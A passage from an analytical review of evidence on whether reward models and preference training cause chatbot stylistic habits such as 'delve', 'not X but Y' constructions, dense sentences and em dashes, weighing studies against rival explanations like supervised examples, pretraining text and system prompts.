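The researchers tested people rather than a reward model, to see whether annotators might favour such words. Instruct wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of about equal length in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because companies often hire annotators in the Global South, and excluded nearly half for careless or incomplete work. The rest preferred the version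 with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

That margin is less certain than it looks. It is statistically significant if all 4,039 ratings are independent, but they may not be, because each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The significance test they report for this model compares the rate with zero, not 50%. In pairs where one version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, although a preference for such words would put the rate above 50%.

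Even taken at face value, the preference is probably too weak to explain the growth by itself. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. If the gap were constant, making "underscore" 29 times as common would require an optimisation pressure β of about 35 (a KL coefficient of about 0.03). With the coefficient of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO in their formatting experiments, the word would become only about 2.6 times as common. The 0.1 points are also for a whole abstract full of such words, not for one word. A reward model could have exaggerated the preference, though nobody has measured this for "underscore". Reward models did exaggerate the preference for length. On WebGPT, the longer response won only 55.7% of comparisons, but reward and length had a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same prompt.

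Juzek and Ward also did not test "delve" directly. They removed any abstract containing it or 20 other notorious words, because participants might have recognised them as signs of a chatbot. Scoring pairs of texts that differ only in using "delve into" or "examine" would be a direct test.

### "Not X but Y"

Chatbots are also known for denying one description to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) calls this epanorthosis, the classical figure of speech in which speakers correct what they have just said. He counted it in texts by people and by three Claude models of different sizes.

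In speeches, the models used the rhetorical figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other five kinds of writing showed no significant difference. Boggia tested all seven kinds without correcting for multiple comparisons, and he accepts that neither result would remain significant under a strict correction. His human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson. The counting program may hide part of the difference. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the cases it found in model writing were genuine, but only 17% of those in human writing were. If the English version makes similar mistakes, the human rates are much too high.

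Boggia thinks preference training is probably the decisive cause of the figure, because annotators like confident answers. He says this is an inference, and he tested neither a reward model nor a model from before preference training. He found that fine-tuning a model on suitable examples removed the figure almost entirely in Italian, so supervised examples could also have introduced it.

*Not X, but When* (2026) compared how often models used the equivalent Mandarin construction at different stages of training. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, and people used it 0.942 times. The study also tested 12 checkpoints from five families of open models, taken before and after supervised fine-tuning and, for two families, after DPO. Their rates ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten of the twelve were below 0.5. So preference training doesn't automatically make models overuse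 the construction. Something in commercial models' training may cause the overuse, but those models also differ from the open ones in size and data.

The closest test of a reward concerns clauses with "rather than". For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the researchers scored sentences from scientific papers with and without such a clause, and all four of their reward models preferred the version with it. They also tried a third version, in which a clause of the same length made no contrast. This allows them to split the gain:

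gain from the "rather than" clause = gain from a neutral clause + extra gain from the contrast.

Adding the neutral clause accounted for most of the gain in reward, and longer clauses raised the reward more. Only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the contrast to the neutral clause in sentences from 2019, which chatbots could not have influenced. Without the neutral clause for comparison, the researchers would have mistaken a preference for extra text for a preference for contrast. The evidence for "not X but Y" is indirect, because they didn't train a policy and "rather than" is a milder construction than the one in Boggia's example.

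### Sentences that are hard to read

A reward for brevity can also affect style. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied constructions that slow readers down, such as stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and relative clauses without "that". As a baseline, they translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. Text from recent commercial models generally contained more of these constructions than its translated version. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but text from older Llama models changed much less, so translation alone doesn't explain the difference.

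Among the Olmo models, the effect was smallest in the base model, larger in the Instruct version and largest in the Think version, which reasons before answering. Instruct and Think are separate branches of training, so this order doesn't show that the effect grew steadily during training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), developers made Olmo 3 Instruct by taking the Think model after its supervised stage and fine-tuning it on different examples. Both versions then went through DPO and the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the gap between them could come from the supervised examples or the preference pairs.

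Clark and colleagues propose that rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code, together with limits on length, favour dense language. To test this, they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn structured data into English sentences. A correct sentence could include or omit an optional word such as "that", and some runs subtracted a length penalty from the reward. In every run with a length penalty but no KL penalty, the model ended up almost always leaving out the optional word. Adding a KL penalty made the shift more gradual. The model also began to omit "that" more often in other phrases where it was optional. Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted towards its shorter form, and only without a KL penalty.

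These interventions are evidence that this pressure can make a model drop "that". It remains a hypothesis that the same pressure makes commercial models stack nouns or use "calendar" as a verb. In the runs without either penalty, final use of the short form ranged from 0% to 100%, depending only on the random seed. A habit can therefore spread through a policy by chance, without any reward favouring it, so a single before-and-after comparison can't show that a reward caused the growth.

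### Em dashes

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reward models favour em dashes. The most detailed study of em dashes in language models' writing, *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), measured only how often they appear. In essays, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1, GPT-5.4 used 1.4 and two Llama models used none. Eight essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate falls within the human range.

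Freeburg argues that models first learn to use dashes as dividers from Markdown, a formatting code common on technical websites, and that RLHF then amplifies or suppresses the habit. The only comparison of a model before and after instruction training is weak evidence against amplification. Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words before the training and none in about 9,200 words after it. If both versions used dashes equally often, all four would still fall in the earlier version's text about 5% of the time. Differences between companies' models don't isolate the effect of RLHF either, as Freeburg acknowledges, because the companies also use different data, examples and instructions.

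Researchers could easily make counterfactual pairs by replacing em dashes with commas, colons or brackets. If several reward models scored the versions with dashes no higher, researchers could then look for the cause in the training text.

### Separating a reward from its rivals

Pretraining text is the main alternative to rewards as an explanation for em dashes, whether the dashes come from Markdown or, as the engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested, from nineteenth-century books. Measuring em dash use in the base model would help test this, but base models don't reliably answer questions unless the prompt includes example answers, and the model may copy their style. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this problem by giving base models the same three examples in two forms, one with lists and Markdown emphasis and one without. If a base model used lists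 only after seeing the first form, the lists would have come from the prompt.

Supervised examples are harder to rule out as a cause, because most published comparisons skip the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For example, if bold text appears in 5% of a base model's responses, 30% after supervised fine-tuning and 40% after reinforcement learning, the supervised stage multiplied the odds of bold text by 8.1 and reinforcement learning multiplied them by 1.6. Someone who compared only the first and last figures could attribute the whole 12.7-fold increase to the reward.

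A model can also pick up habits from text written by earlier models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that Olmo 3 Instruct learned partly from examples written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If one of OpenAI's rewards gave those models a habit, Olmo could have picked it up even if none of its own rewards favoured it. The preference pairs used in DPO can pass on habits in the same way. The Olmo 3 family also includes six models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. A habit that grows in those models can't come from supervised examples or preference pairs, although the pretraining text may also contain chatbot writing.

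System prompts can produce or hide a habit without any training. When Freeburg told Claude Opus 4.6 to write prose without Markdown, its em dashes fell from 9.1 to 0.2 per 1,000 words, although the instruction didn't mention dashes. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. Two chat applications that run the same model could therefore differ greatly in style if they have different hidden system prompts.

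| Rival explanation | Comparison that separates it from a reward effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model and the trained model on the same prompts, with plain and formatted examples for the base model |
| Supervised examples | Checkpoints just before and just after reinforcement learning, with the reward changed in one of two otherwise identical runs |
| Text from earlier models | Two copies of one base model, fine-tuned on human and chatbot answers to the same prompts, then trained against the same reward |
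| System prompt | The same model with and without the prompt |

The last table gives the evidence so far for each habit and the rival that most needs testing.

| Habit | Evidence reached | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Intervention, in small models from 2023 | Supervised examples |
| Bold text and lists | Intervention, with deliberately biased reward models | Supervised examples |
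| Emoji | Preference, but reward models disagree | System prompts |
| "Delve" and similar words | Growth; no test of a reward | Supervised examples |
| "Not X but Y" | Indirect: preference for "rather than" clauses, mostly because they add text | Text from earlier models |
| Hard-to-read sentences | Intervention for dropping "that"; differences between model versions for the rest | Supervised examples |
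| Em dashes | None | Pretraining text |
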